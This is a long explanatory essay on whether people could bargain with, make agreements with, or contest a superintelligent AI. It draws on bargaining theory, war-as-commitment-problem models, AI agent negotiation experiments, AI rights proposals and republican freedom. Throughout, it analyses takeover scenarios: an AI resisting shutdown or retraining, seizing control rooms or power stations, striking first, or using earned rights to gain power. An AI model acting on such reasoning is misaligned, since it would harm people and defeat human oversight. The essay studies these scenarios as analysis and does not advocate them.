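The British House of Commons committee on science and technology then asked for the full report, and Anthropic declined. In a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair accepts that there is a case for not publishing secrets, but asks for a confidential copy within a week. The EU court dealt with a similar conflict in the Austrian credit case by requiring the company to show its alleged secrets to a court or regulator, which then decides what the customer may see.

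This is opacity in Rost's sense, and a legislature could overcome it with a disclosure law. Committee members would then have to make sense of what they read. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations are uncertain what to make of it.

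## What would people have to bargain with?

A town that cannot follow the evidence about its power cut might still get its electricity back by offering the grid's AI something it needs. This kind of bargaining power depends on how much the two sides gain from a deal and what each would have if the talks failed, not on who is right.

Suppose that people and an AI can produce 100 units of value together and must agree how to divide them. Each has an outside option of 10 units, so cooperation creates a surplus of 80. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash listed some conditions that a reasonable division should meet, such as wasting nothing and treating identical bargainers alike, and proved that only one rule meets them all. The rule picks the division that makes this product as large as possible:

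(people's share − people's outside option) × (AI's share − AI's outside option)

When the two sides divide a fixed total, each gets its outside option plus half the surplus. Here, each gets 10 + 40 = 50 of the 100 units.

Nash's rule does not account for negotiating skill. If the AI negotiates so well that it takes 90% of the surplus, people get 10 + 8 = 18 units. If the AI instead learns to produce 90 units without help, the surplus vanishes, and people get 10 units however well they negotiate.

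| AI's outside option | Surplus | People's share, even split | People's share if the AI takes 90% of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 50 | 18 |
| 50 | 40 | 30 | 14 |
| 80 | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The AI's bargaining skill alone reduces people's gain from 40 units to 8. But an AI that needs people has to leave them something, and they can look for better negotiators. Once it no longer needs them, even the best negotiator cannot get them more than 10 units, so being needed matters more than negotiating skill. People's own outside option matters too. If it rose from 10 units to 40, they would get 45 units from the skilled AI instead of 18, which is a good reason for the town to have its gas turbine.

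Muthoo (2000) argues in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* that a threat to leave improves a bargainer's terms only if leaving would be better than the deal they would otherwise get. Suppose a seller would accept £50,000 for a house and a buyer would pay £70,000. If both are equally patient, they will probably agree on £60,000. A rival offer of £65,000 would raise the price to £65,000, but an offer of £59,000 would not change it, because the buyer knows that the seller would rather have £60,000.

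If that is right, the AI's outside option does not harm people until it passes 50 units. Above 50, the AI gets what it could have had alone, and when that reaches 90, people are again left with 10. People would therefore get no warning from the terms of their deals while the AI's independence grew from 10 to 50, and those terms would worsen steadily after that.

Patience also brings bargaining power. If Muthoo's buyer desperately needs somewhere to live, the price might reach £69,000. A town with an unheated hospital is in the same position. Stockpiles let a side wait longer. Margaret Thatcher's government had Britain's Coal Board build up a year's worth of coal before confronting the miners' union, and an AI that expected a dispute could stockpile spare parts.

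### Negotiations between stronger and weaker AIs

Nobody can yet measure how much of a surplus a superintelligence would take, but in *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had today's stronger and weaker models negotiate the prices of real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. The seller knew an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget and could walk away.

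Weaker models that sold to DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, received 7–14% less than DeepSeek-R1 did when it sold to a copy of itself. Weaker models that bought from DeepSeek-R1 paid 1–2% more than its copy did. Within a model family, larger models got better deals.

Weaker agents also made unforced mistakes. The smallest model in the main comparison exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases. Some buyers revealed a generous budget early, despite instructions to reveal it only if necessary. Sellers then aimed for that figure, and some buyers accepted prices above the list price.

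All the parties in these experiments were AIs, so the experiments could not test whether a human client would have noticed. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) did test this. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and the agents then traded without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times, and the employees actually exchanged the goods traded in one run, which had 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In two of the other runs, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus 4.5, the company's best at the time.

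For the same item, an agent running Opus, the stronger model, got $2.68 more than one running Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences were 12–13% of the average price, which was about $20. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect on prices.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. They had seen the results of all four runs but did not know which model had represented them.

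This was a pilot with volunteers from one company trading inexpensive things, and they may not have looked closely. However, a modest difference in price can mean a large difference in what people gain. Muthoo's seller gains £10,000 from a price of £60,000. If a weak agent sold the house for 10% less, she would lose £6,000, which is 60% of her gain. She would still be better off than if she hadn't sold, so she might never complain.

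Anthropic could detect the disadvantage because it had run the same market several times. A town could do something similar by giving the same instructions to agents from several developers and comparing the terms they got in mock negotiations. This would help the town choose the best agent available, but it wouldn't show what terms a perfect agent would have got.

### What people hold, and for how long

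Although better agents can narrow a gap in skill, they can't make an AI depend on people. AI currently depends on people for almost everything physical, and for much else.

The clearest example of something people could bargain with is their work making computer chips. Thousands of people run the chip factories and their suppliers, and the cost of a factory doubles about every four years, according to a rule of thumb called Rock's law. If people refused to make chips, the ones already in data centres would keep working for years, so the refusal would limit an AI's growth long before it threatened its survival. People would have this leverage until machines could build and run the whole supply chain.

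Cutting an AI's electricity supply would stop it in seconds, but people can give up this leverage in a day. The country in the example has already done so by letting the AI run its power stations. An AI in an ordinary data centre would no longer be vulnerable to this threat once it had generators and fuel that people did not control.

Physical labour may give people leverage for longer than office work, because a robot that can repair a substation in a storm is harder to copy than a program. The AI's developers would have to build, ship and maintain each one. Even so, repair crews would lose most of their leverage once robots could do the urgent repairs, even if people still had to do the rest.

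People can hold legal title to land, power stations and data centres without being useful. A shareholder who understands nothing about a company still receives the dividend. In principle, people could keep such claims for centuries, but the value of the claims depends on courts and police enforcing them. An AI that controlled enforcement could end them overnight. Legal title also gives less protection to the many people who own very little.

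The ability to shut an AI down matters in a negotiation only if the AI would rather keep running and believes that people would actually shut it down. Muthoo's point about empty threats applies if switching off the AI would black out the country, because the AI would then have little reason to believe the threat. The threat is credible only while engineers can still run the grid by hand, so they would need to practice regularly.

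Finally, people could bargain with their knowledge of what they want. An AI that is trying to please them needs that information, while one with other aims may need it only to manipulate them. Either way, people give it up easily. In Project Deal, a short interview taught one agent enough about its client's taste that it bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. A few more questions would have revealed that he had one. Future preferences are harder to give away because people haven't formed them yet.

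These assets also belong to different groups. The town owns the land under one substation, the ministry controls the switches, and a company abroad makes the chips. An AI that needed all of them to cooperate would be in a weak position, but one that could buy chips from a rival firm or win over the ministry could ignore the town.

### Would a superior AI go on trading with people?

Even if AI did every job better than every person, many economists would expect people and AI to keep trading because of comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo explained in 1817. Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth...* that people misapply this principle.

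Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania is slower at both and needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. Suppose instead that Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each country still ends up with 30 of each, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Sylvania has something to sell because Freedonia's time is limited and is better spent on buns.

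*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a Noahpinion post by the economics writer Noah Smith, applies the idea of comparative advantage to computing power. Suppose a certain amount of it could produce either $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in an hour, while a human doctor produces $200 worth of care. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000. The AI therefore does the engineering, and the human keeps seeing patients despite producing a fifth as much care as the AI could. Smith argues that making AI more plentiful does not change this, because a richer world also finds more valuable things for AI to do.

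The argument works only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. A shortage of chips would do this, because people don't need chips to survive, but they do need energy and land. If energy were the only limit on AI, its owners might outbid people for fuel and even food. Smith notes that farms already take most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves households short. He expects governments to step in before people starve, and now recommends laws that limit how much energy and land data centres use.

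Matthew Barnett is more pessimistic in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, which starts from a standard model of an economy. If L is the amount of labour, K the amount of capital (such as factories and roads) and A the level of technology, then

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

where a and b are positive and add up to at most 1. AGI that can replace people in every job acts like an enormous increase in L. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, ten times as much labour cuts the wage by 60% if nothing else changes. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage recovers completely. But land and some other inputs can't grow. If they reduce b to 0.3, the wage falls by about a fifth when labour and capital both grow tenfold, and by half when both grow a thousandfold.

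Better technology raises A and could outweigh this decline for many years, but Barnett thinks it cannot do so forever, because productivity growth of only 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129. In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, since workers died and labour became scarce again. If AGIs can do the same work, wages can fall to the cost of running an AGI, which may be much lower than the cost of feeding a person. In early 2025 Barnett guessed that wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

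Comparative advantage does not prevent this. It guarantees that both sides gain from trading, but the gain can be too small to buy a meal. Barnett does not predict starvation, because people could live on dividends, government payments or charity. Their security would then come from what they owned or could vote for, and their work would give them almost no leverage.

Some work might keep its value because customers want a person to do it. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, mentions the "relational sector" as something that might stay scarce. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives professional sport and companionship as examples, but points out that people still keep horses for entertainment, though far fewer than before cars. Such jobs would also give people leverage mainly over each other. They would give people leverage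 over a superintelligence only if it wanted human company itself or worked for somebody who did.

Beyond the problem of low wages, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not have a reason to spare Earth just because doing so was easy. Some optimists expect it to leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. Earth receives less than a two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that collected all the rest would give up almost nothing by sparing it. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, whose fortune was $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault could easily afford but would not have a reason to pay on that account.

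Nor could people necessarily buy the sunlight. To get $77 from Arnault for a biscuit, you need him to want the biscuit and to have no cheaper way of getting one. A superintelligence could probably use Earth's share of sunlight to produce more of what it wanted than people could. Ricardo's arithmetic takes for granted that Sylvania and its workers will still be there tomorrow. It cannot show that Freedonia would do better by trading with Sylvania than by taking its land. An AI that cared only about output would trade with people only if

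gain from trading with them > gain from using their land and energy − cost of taking these

The principle of comparative advantage shows that a superintelligence could gain something by trading with people, but not that it would gain more than by taking what they have. Laws and physical defences can make taking less worthwhile, and so could the AI's own values.

The three writers agree on Ricardo's principle but make different assumptions about the conditions in which it would apply. Smith's hopeful conclusion assumes that people own the AI, and that either a bottleneck affects AI alone or governments protect people's share of energy and land. Barnett's conclusion assumes that AGI replaces people in every kind of work while some essential inputs stay fixed. Yudkowsky's assumes an AI that seeks as much energy as it can get, can take it, and does not care about people. If it cared about them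 even a little, the outcome could be very different, because Yudkowsky calculates that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

In the example with 100 units, people could always fall back on their 10. Yudkowsky in effect argues that the AI could take those as well. Owning a gas turbine improves the town's position only while nobody can seize it.

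### Can weakness be an advantage?

As long as the AI needs something from people, they may be able to get good terms for it without matching the AI's skill. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, denies that intelligence, wealth or strength is always an advantage in a negotiation. He argues that "weakness is often strength", and that what counts is the power to bind oneself.

In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, so he would now be better off walking away than paying any higher price. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept it, however clever she is. Union leaders do something similar when they stir up their members until any leader who accepted less than the full demand would lose the job.

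The town could pass a bylaw, which the council could not repeal for six months, barring the grid's repair crews from its land until the power returns. It could also send a negotiator with no authority to make concessions. This would be a useful precaution against a persuasive AI, because persuading the negotiator would achieve nothing.

Binding yourself to a demand can change how two sides divide a surplus, but it can't create one. In the example with 100 units, suppose people bind themselves to accept no less than 85. If the AI could get only 10 without a deal, it does better to take the remaining 15, however skilled it is at bargaining. But if it could make 90 alone, it will refuse any demand above 10, and the commitment only guarantees that there is no deal.

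Commitments can also go wrong. According to Schelling, they work only if the other side can see and understand them, and they lead to deadlock if both sides make incompatible ones. A third party can sometimes undo them. The seller in his example could pay whoever holds the bet to cancel it, and an AI might likewise persuade the town's councillors to find a loophole.

The tactic may work better against an opponent that predicts well. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, both die. As a comment in the online discussion *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out, someone who has firmly decided not to swerve beats even a perfect predictor, because the predictor foresees that decision and has to choose between swerving and dying.

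In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams studied the simplest games of this type, in which two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes without ties. There are 78 such games. In only six of them, including Chicken, a perfect predictor ends up with an inferior outcome while the other player gets its favourite, provided the other player knows about the predictor's ability. But Chicken closely resembles a negotiation in which each side waits for the other to give in.

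However, prediction would end bluffing, so only people who really can't back down would have the advantage. A town that only pretended its bylaw was permanent would fool an ordinary company more easily than a system that could predict the council's vote. Human commitments are rarely absolute, and a good predictor would predict that most councils will give way when the hospital's fuel runs low.

A superintelligence could also decline the game or change the payoffs, as the same comment suggests God would. The grid's AI could do that by building a second line around the substation before the dispute began. It could also commit itself first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. Such agents give in to any commitment they learn about in time, so each has a reason to bind itself before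 it learns what the others have done. A faster thinker should usually manage to commit first. If both sides commit before learning what the other has done, they may end up carrying out threats that neither wanted to carry out. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* expects a superintelligence to find a way to avoid this, but a solution that protected it from threats in general would also protect it from the town's.

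People's one defence in such a race is their limited ability to recognise the AI's commitments, since a commitment works only on someone who can recognise it. A superintelligence might be able to infer the town's resolve from its records and its councillors' behaviour, but the town could not inspect the AI well enough to know whether its ultimatum was final. The AI might have to prove that it was, for example by dismantling the line to the town. If people cannot tell whether the AI's threats are binding, however, they cannot rely on its promises either.

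## Would an agreement between people and a superintelligence hold?

Suppose the town and the grid's AI reach a deal. The town idles its smelter at peak hours, and the AI promises never to cut the town off again. A year later, the AI finishes a second power line that bypasses the town's substation, and it no longer needs the town's cooperation. If the AI obeys courts, the town can sue. But no court could enforce an agreement between humanity as a whole and a superintelligence strong enough to ignore judges, so that agreement would last only while both sides preferred to keep it.

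Governments also face the problem of whether their agreements with each other will hold, so the best-developed theory of such agreements comes from the study of war. War is costly, so both sides would do better to agree in advance to the outcome that fighting would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) tries to explain why even leaders who weigh these costs still go to war.

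Suppose people and an AI dispute something worth 1 unit. The AI would win a conflict with probability 0.3, and conflict would do 0.1 units of harm to each side. Conflict might mean people shutting the AI down against its resistance, or the AI seizing the control rooms. It is then worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the AI and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to people, so both prefer any deal that gives the AI between 0.2 and 0.4. The width of this range is the total harm to the two sides. As long as conflict does some harm, there is a deal that both prefer to it.

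Fearon finds two main reasons why rational parties might still fail to agree. One is private information. If the AI knows that its chance of winning is 0.6, it will want at least 0.5, but people who believe the chance is 0.3 will offer at most 0.4. The AI could tell them the truth, but a weaker AI would have reason to make the same claim. Before the war of 1904–05, Russia underestimated Japan's forces. Japan could not correct the mistake by saying its forces were strong, and revealing its plan to win might have spoiled the plan. Similarly, if an AI had found a way into the control rooms, engineers would fix the flaw as soon as the AI demonstrated it.

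The other reason is the commitment problem. Both sides may know everything relevant and want the same deal, but one will have a reason to break it later.

### A deal that both sides want and cannot make

Commitment problems often arise when power is shifting. In a simplified version of Fearon's model, a prize worth 1 is at stake between people and an AI in each of two periods. The AI would win a conflict with probability 0.3 now and 0.9 later. Each side loses 0.1 if they fight, and whoever wins now keeps the prize in both periods.

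If people act now, they can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3, and the AI can expect 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5. The total is 1.8, while peace would leave 2 to share, so both sides would prefer a deal that gave people 1.4 and the AI 0.6.

But the AI cannot credibly promise to stick to that deal. In the second period it could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a conflict, so it will not settle for less, and people will get at most 0.2. Even if the AI gives up the entire first prize, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to people. They therefore act now, which leaves both sides worse off than the deal would have.

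Fearon points out that a declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. People in this example act out of that fear, not because they expect an attack. The AI may foresee this action and strike first.

Smaller shifts in power are less dangerous. If the AI's later chance of winning were 0.7 instead of 0.9, people could get up to 1.4 from peace and would have no need to act. Peace is also easier to keep when conflict does more damage. If each side lost 0.2 in a conflict, acting now would be worth 1.2 to people and peace up to 1.3.

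Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general rule: bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the surplus that peace saves. In one version of the model, conflict destroys a fraction d of everything at stake. If both sides are patient, peace is impossible when one side's chance of winning is about to jump by more than

d / (1 − d)

A jump of more than 25 percentage points is enough if conflict would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, but no jump is large enough if conflict would destroy half.

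Powell also discusses bargaining over sources of power, such as strategic territory. If each concession shifts power only slightly, the two sides need never fight, but the weaker one may keep conceding. A government might therefore keep the peace with a superintelligence by handing over its power stations one at a time, until it had none left.

### Why the problem may be worse with AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity. He argues that the usual obstacles to a bargain would be especially large.

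It would be hard to estimate who would win a war between people and AI. Armies can study their rivals' weapons and past wars, but people and AI have never fought one, and a benchmark score does not translate into a chance of winning. The two sides might also analyse the same evidence differently, and people who think of AI as a docile tool might not consider bargaining with it at all.

AI could also produce the kind of sudden jump in power that is a danger under Powell's rule. Goldstein mentions abilities that appear abruptly as developers train larger models, and AIs that improve themselves. Some of the things people would most like to bargain for would also shift power. An AI would lose power by accepting an off-switch and gain it by winning the right to improve itself. People who want to contest an AI's decisions would therefore find the power to overrule it among the hardest things to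 obtain by bargaining.

Agreements also need limits that both sides recognise. Schelling called these focal points, and his examples include rivers, national borders and the rule against using poison gas. Many work because each side has something similar to lose. Goldstein notes that an AI may have no cities or civilians, so people could not offer to spare its civilians if it spared theirs. Its data centres might also stand in the middle of human cities. Even in ordinary agreements, a clear limit is easier to keep to than a vague one. If an AI promises a town that it will never cut off the hospital, both can tell when the promise has been broken, but they could argue for years about a promise to make only reasonable cuts.

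Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI's abilities, limits on how fast those abilities grow, and more similarity between AIs and people. AIs might have a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, or take part in democratic government. Limiting growth addresses the two-period problem most directly, because without the jump from 0.3 to 0.9 there would be a deal that both sides could keep.

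Goldstein does not extend the analysis to AIs vastly stronger than people. People who step on an anthill do not bargain with the ants, because the ants can do them almost no harm. In Fearon's terms, an AI that was certain to win at no cost would accept nothing less than everything in dispute. Peace would still be possible, but people would get nothing from it unless the AI cared about them or wanted something only they could provide.

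### Giving an AI something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), Salib and Goldstein argue that people could make peace more attractive by giving AIs some of the legal rights that companies have. They mean AIs that can plan strategically and whose goals conflict with people's.

Under current law, such an AI is its developer's property. The developer would want to replace it with a model whose goals were closer to the developer's, and the police and courts would side with the developer. The AI would have a reason to resist, and people would have a reason to act before it could. An "attack" by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, while an attack by the AI is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. The payoffs are illustrative, and only their order matters.

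| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

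Salib and Goldstein find that a right not to be deleted would be an unreliable remedy. It could work if it shifted 1,500 units from people to an AI that obeys them. The AI would then get 1,500 by obeying instead of 1,000 by fighting, and people would get 3,500 instead of the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work, because giving the AI more than 1,000 would leave people with less than 3,000. People would also be tempted to repeal the right, because everything the AI gained from it would be taken from them.

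Both sides gain from a contract. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. Salib and Goldstein describe a single sale in which honest trade gives each side 3 units and no trade gives each side 1. A side that cheats an honest partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0, so without a court neither side dares to trade. If a court makes cheats pay damages, cheating yields only 2, less than honest trade, so both sides keep their word.

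The AI would also need property rights, so that nobody could confiscate its earnings. It would need the right to sue people who damaged it or its property, because otherwise they could get good terms by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a right to improve themselves, to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private, because these rights could upset the balance of power.

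A contract not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attacker could abolish the court. But courts can enforce small trades, and the gains from them add up. At 3 units each, 1,667 trades are worth slightly more than the 5,000 units from a successful attack, and an attack would end trading. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence, and Israelis given shares to trade in an experiment became more likely to vote for peace. However, these people had roughly similar abilities, and none could have done every job better than the others.

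### Would repeated trade be enough?

Repetition does not always produce cooperation. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting every day does not help them, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate. Salib and Goldstein avoid this problem only by making trade so valuable that neither side wants to attack. Even then, each side should attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting rights early would reassure the AI, because people would be giving up profits they could have taken.

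The result also holds only if both sides are very patient. Salib and Goldstein ignore that people, and perhaps AIs, value distant gains less than immediate ones. They say that accounting for this would generally just mean more trades are needed, but that is true only if the effect is small. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 after each trade that trading will end for good. All the trades together are then worth 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 units on average, however long the two sides hope to continue, which is less than the 5,000 from an attack. For trade to be worth more, the chance of its ending after each trade would have to be below 6 in 10,000.

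A more serious problem is that the attacker gets 5,000 only once, while the gains from trade keep accumulating. An AI that seized the world's power stations would get electricity from them every year. Fearon and Powell allow for this by letting the winner keep the prize in every later period. On that assumption, patience does not necessarily favour trade. The choice then depends on Yudkowsky's comparison between trading with people and taking what they have.

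### What is left for a superintelligence?

Salib and Goldstein stress that their proposal to give AIs rights is for AIs of moderate power, which they define as roughly as capable as people, with a wide margin in both directions. People can control a low-power AI without giving it rights. A high-power AI could reliably overpower humanity, and they write that if one arrives, "we are dead either way", whether or not it has rights.

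Salib and Goldstein classify AIs by what they can do to people, so a superintelligence that still depended on people for equipment or labour might not belong in the high-power group. To ignore the losses from conflict, it would need cheap weapons that left the world's resources intact and worked too fast for people to destroy what it wanted. Like Smith, they expect comparative advantage to give even a very capable AI reasons to trade, unless it runs short of energy. They expect it would then take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

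A superintelligence could find conquest more profitable than trade even if conflict carried some risk and trade brought some gain. An energy shortage could also give a moderately powerful AI a reason to attack. The capability gap alone therefore does not determine when trade stops protecting people.

In the two-period example, gains from trade can make peace better for people than acting early, but those gains may not last. Suppose peaceful trade adds 0.2 to the total in each period. If the AI leaves all these gains to people, peace is worth up to 1.2 now and 0.4 later, for a total of 1.6, compared with the 1.3 they can expect from acting now. Even if the AI would later win for certain at no cost, people could still get up to 1.4, but only if it chose to share the gains. If it has also stopped gaining anything from trade by then, people can get only the 1.2 from the first period, so they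 would do better to act early, while they still have a good chance of winning.

### Would rights help an AI gain power?

An AI with a bank account could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. If it used its earnings from trade with people to become strong enough to defeat them easily, it would have no further reason to trade.

In response to this objection, Salib and Goldstein argue that rights make little difference to AIs that are very weak or overwhelmingly strong. Their model predicts conflict with a moderately powerful AI unless the AI has rights, so at worst granting rights delays the conflict. They accept that the delay could be disastrous, because people might have won an early conflict but would lose a later one.

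The strength of this argument depends on whether conflict is almost certain without rights. Suppose people would win an early conflict half the time. If conflict is certain without rights, their risk of defeat is 50%, so granting rights is worthwhile even if it carries a 40% risk of a later defeat. But if the chance of conflict without rights is only 20%, their risk of defeat is just 10%, and granting rights at the same 40% risk would leave them much worse off. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other models are possible. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

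They also propose attaching duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and require them to report how they use computing power. An AI with property has something to lose, so fines could deter it. The fines would have to reflect how much power the AI stood to gain by breaking the rule, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. But regulators would first have to detect the violation, and AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

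People could also keep conflict damaging for the AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off-switch that works only some of the time, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. Neither has to guarantee that people would win. In the two-period example, doubling the losses from conflict was enough to make peace possible. But such a system might go off by accident, or a superintelligence might disable it first.

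Salib and Goldstein doubt that people would regret granting AIs rights too early, because people could unite to withdraw those rights if an AI did something frightening. This makes the policy safer but also weakens the promise of rights, since an AI that expects people to cancel its rights after the next scare has less reason to give up a chance to seize power now.

### Promises an AI could believe

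New legal rights would probably take years to enact. In 2025 Lukas Finnveden and other AI safety researchers discussed promises that developers could make sooner. The researchers focused mainly on AIs that have goals of their own but are still too weak to take over. A developer might reward such an AI for revealing those goals, working honestly or helping to expose other AIs.

The less the AI trusts the developer, the larger the share the developer has to offer. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 10% chance of seizing everything it wants, and values any share of that in proportion to its size. It should accept any guaranteed share above 10%. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the developer will keep its word, it will want more than 20%.

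AIs have good reasons to distrust agreements with people. They cannot sue, and their developers control most of what they see and often test them in invented situations. A model as suspicious of tests as Mythos 5.2 would probably wonder whether an offer of payment was also a test. Finnveden suggested that developers reserve a special phrase for statements they guarantee to be true. They would have to keep the phrase out of every deceptive test and stop outsiders from using it. They would also have to give the AI reason to believe they had done so, which is difficult when the developer supplies its training data.

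A developer could also make promises to an AI through a third party that has legal rights. A charity, for instance, could hold money for the AI and sue the developer for breaking the agreement. The developer would have to keep a copy of the model so that the AI still existed to be paid.

Developers have promised much less than this. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but did not promise to act on them. The constitution it published for Claude in 2026 says the company will explain its reasoning, ask for Claude's feedback and aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. Claude could not sue Anthropic for breaking these promises, but if the company kept them, later models would have some evidence of how it behaves.

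All these measures are meant to reassure an AI that is under human control. With a superintelligence, people would need the reassurance. They might be unable to break a promise to it, and it might keep its promises to them only if that served its own aims. People therefore have more to gain from deals with weaker AIs, which might help them examine later models before those models become too powerful to stop, although the later models would not have agreed to any deal themselves.

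## Would it matter if a benevolent AI could not be contested?

A superintelligence that served only its own aims would be less worrying if those aims were good. Suppose the grid's AI wants what is best for people. It has halved power cuts, it has never lied to anyone, and it cut off the town that January evening because that was the only way to prevent a regional blackout. Nobody can overrule it, but it is not obvious that the residents have lost anything worth complaining about.

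### Freedom and permission

The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that it matters, because people who cannot contest a benevolent AI's decisions are not free. Pettit is the best-known modern defender of republicanism, a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome. The Romans contrasted the free person with the slave, who depended on the will of a *dominus*, or master. The slave of a kind master could often do as he pleased, but only because the master allowed it.

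Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines domination as someone's power to interfere in your choice more or less at will, whether or not they ever use it. They interfere if they remove an option, attach a penalty to it, mislead you about it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. An employer who could fire you for talking about politics dominates you in that choice, even if everyone at work talks freely at election time.

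The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared freedom to having open doors. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close them. The town has its electricity back, but by Pettit's standard it is not free, because the AI could still cut off the power.

Pettit cares most about power over basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as speaking, moving house and managing your own affairs. He thinks people have enough protection when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A household without electricity in winter can do very little, so whoever controls the grid has power over most of that household's basic liberties.

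Governments interfere with people all the time, but Pettit thinks they can do so without dominating them if citizens share control of the government through elections, courts and protest. Under his "tough-luck test", if the state builds a prison near your home, you should have good reason to think that you were unlucky under a fair system, and that officials could have reached the decision without being hostile or indifferent to you.

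Pettit's test is meant for a system that people control, so a benevolent AI that answers to nobody does not pass just because it has no ill will towards the town. The town's bad luck would be the kind Pettit has in mind if parliament had decided the order in which towns lose power and a court could hold the AI to that order.

### The pets of kind owners

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of computers that had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak later welcomed the prospect. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) uses Pettit's theory to argue against it. A dog that can roam the house is free only as long as its owner allows it, and people would be in the same position under an AI that cared about them.

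Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replied in the same journal, *AI & Society*. Luck breaks Sparrow's argument into premises, which amount to this:

1. Freedom is something we ought to want.
2. Wanting it means not wanting anything to dominate us.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
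5. We should therefore not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

"Arbitrarily" here means without any control by the people affected, even if the interference is wise. Sparrow defends premise 4 against the objection that a friendly AI would interfere only for our good, replying that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. He argues that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". Rulers must give reasons that citizens accept, and citizens must be able to stop them if the reasons fail to convince. An AI that consulted the residents and listened carefully would meet only the first requirement.

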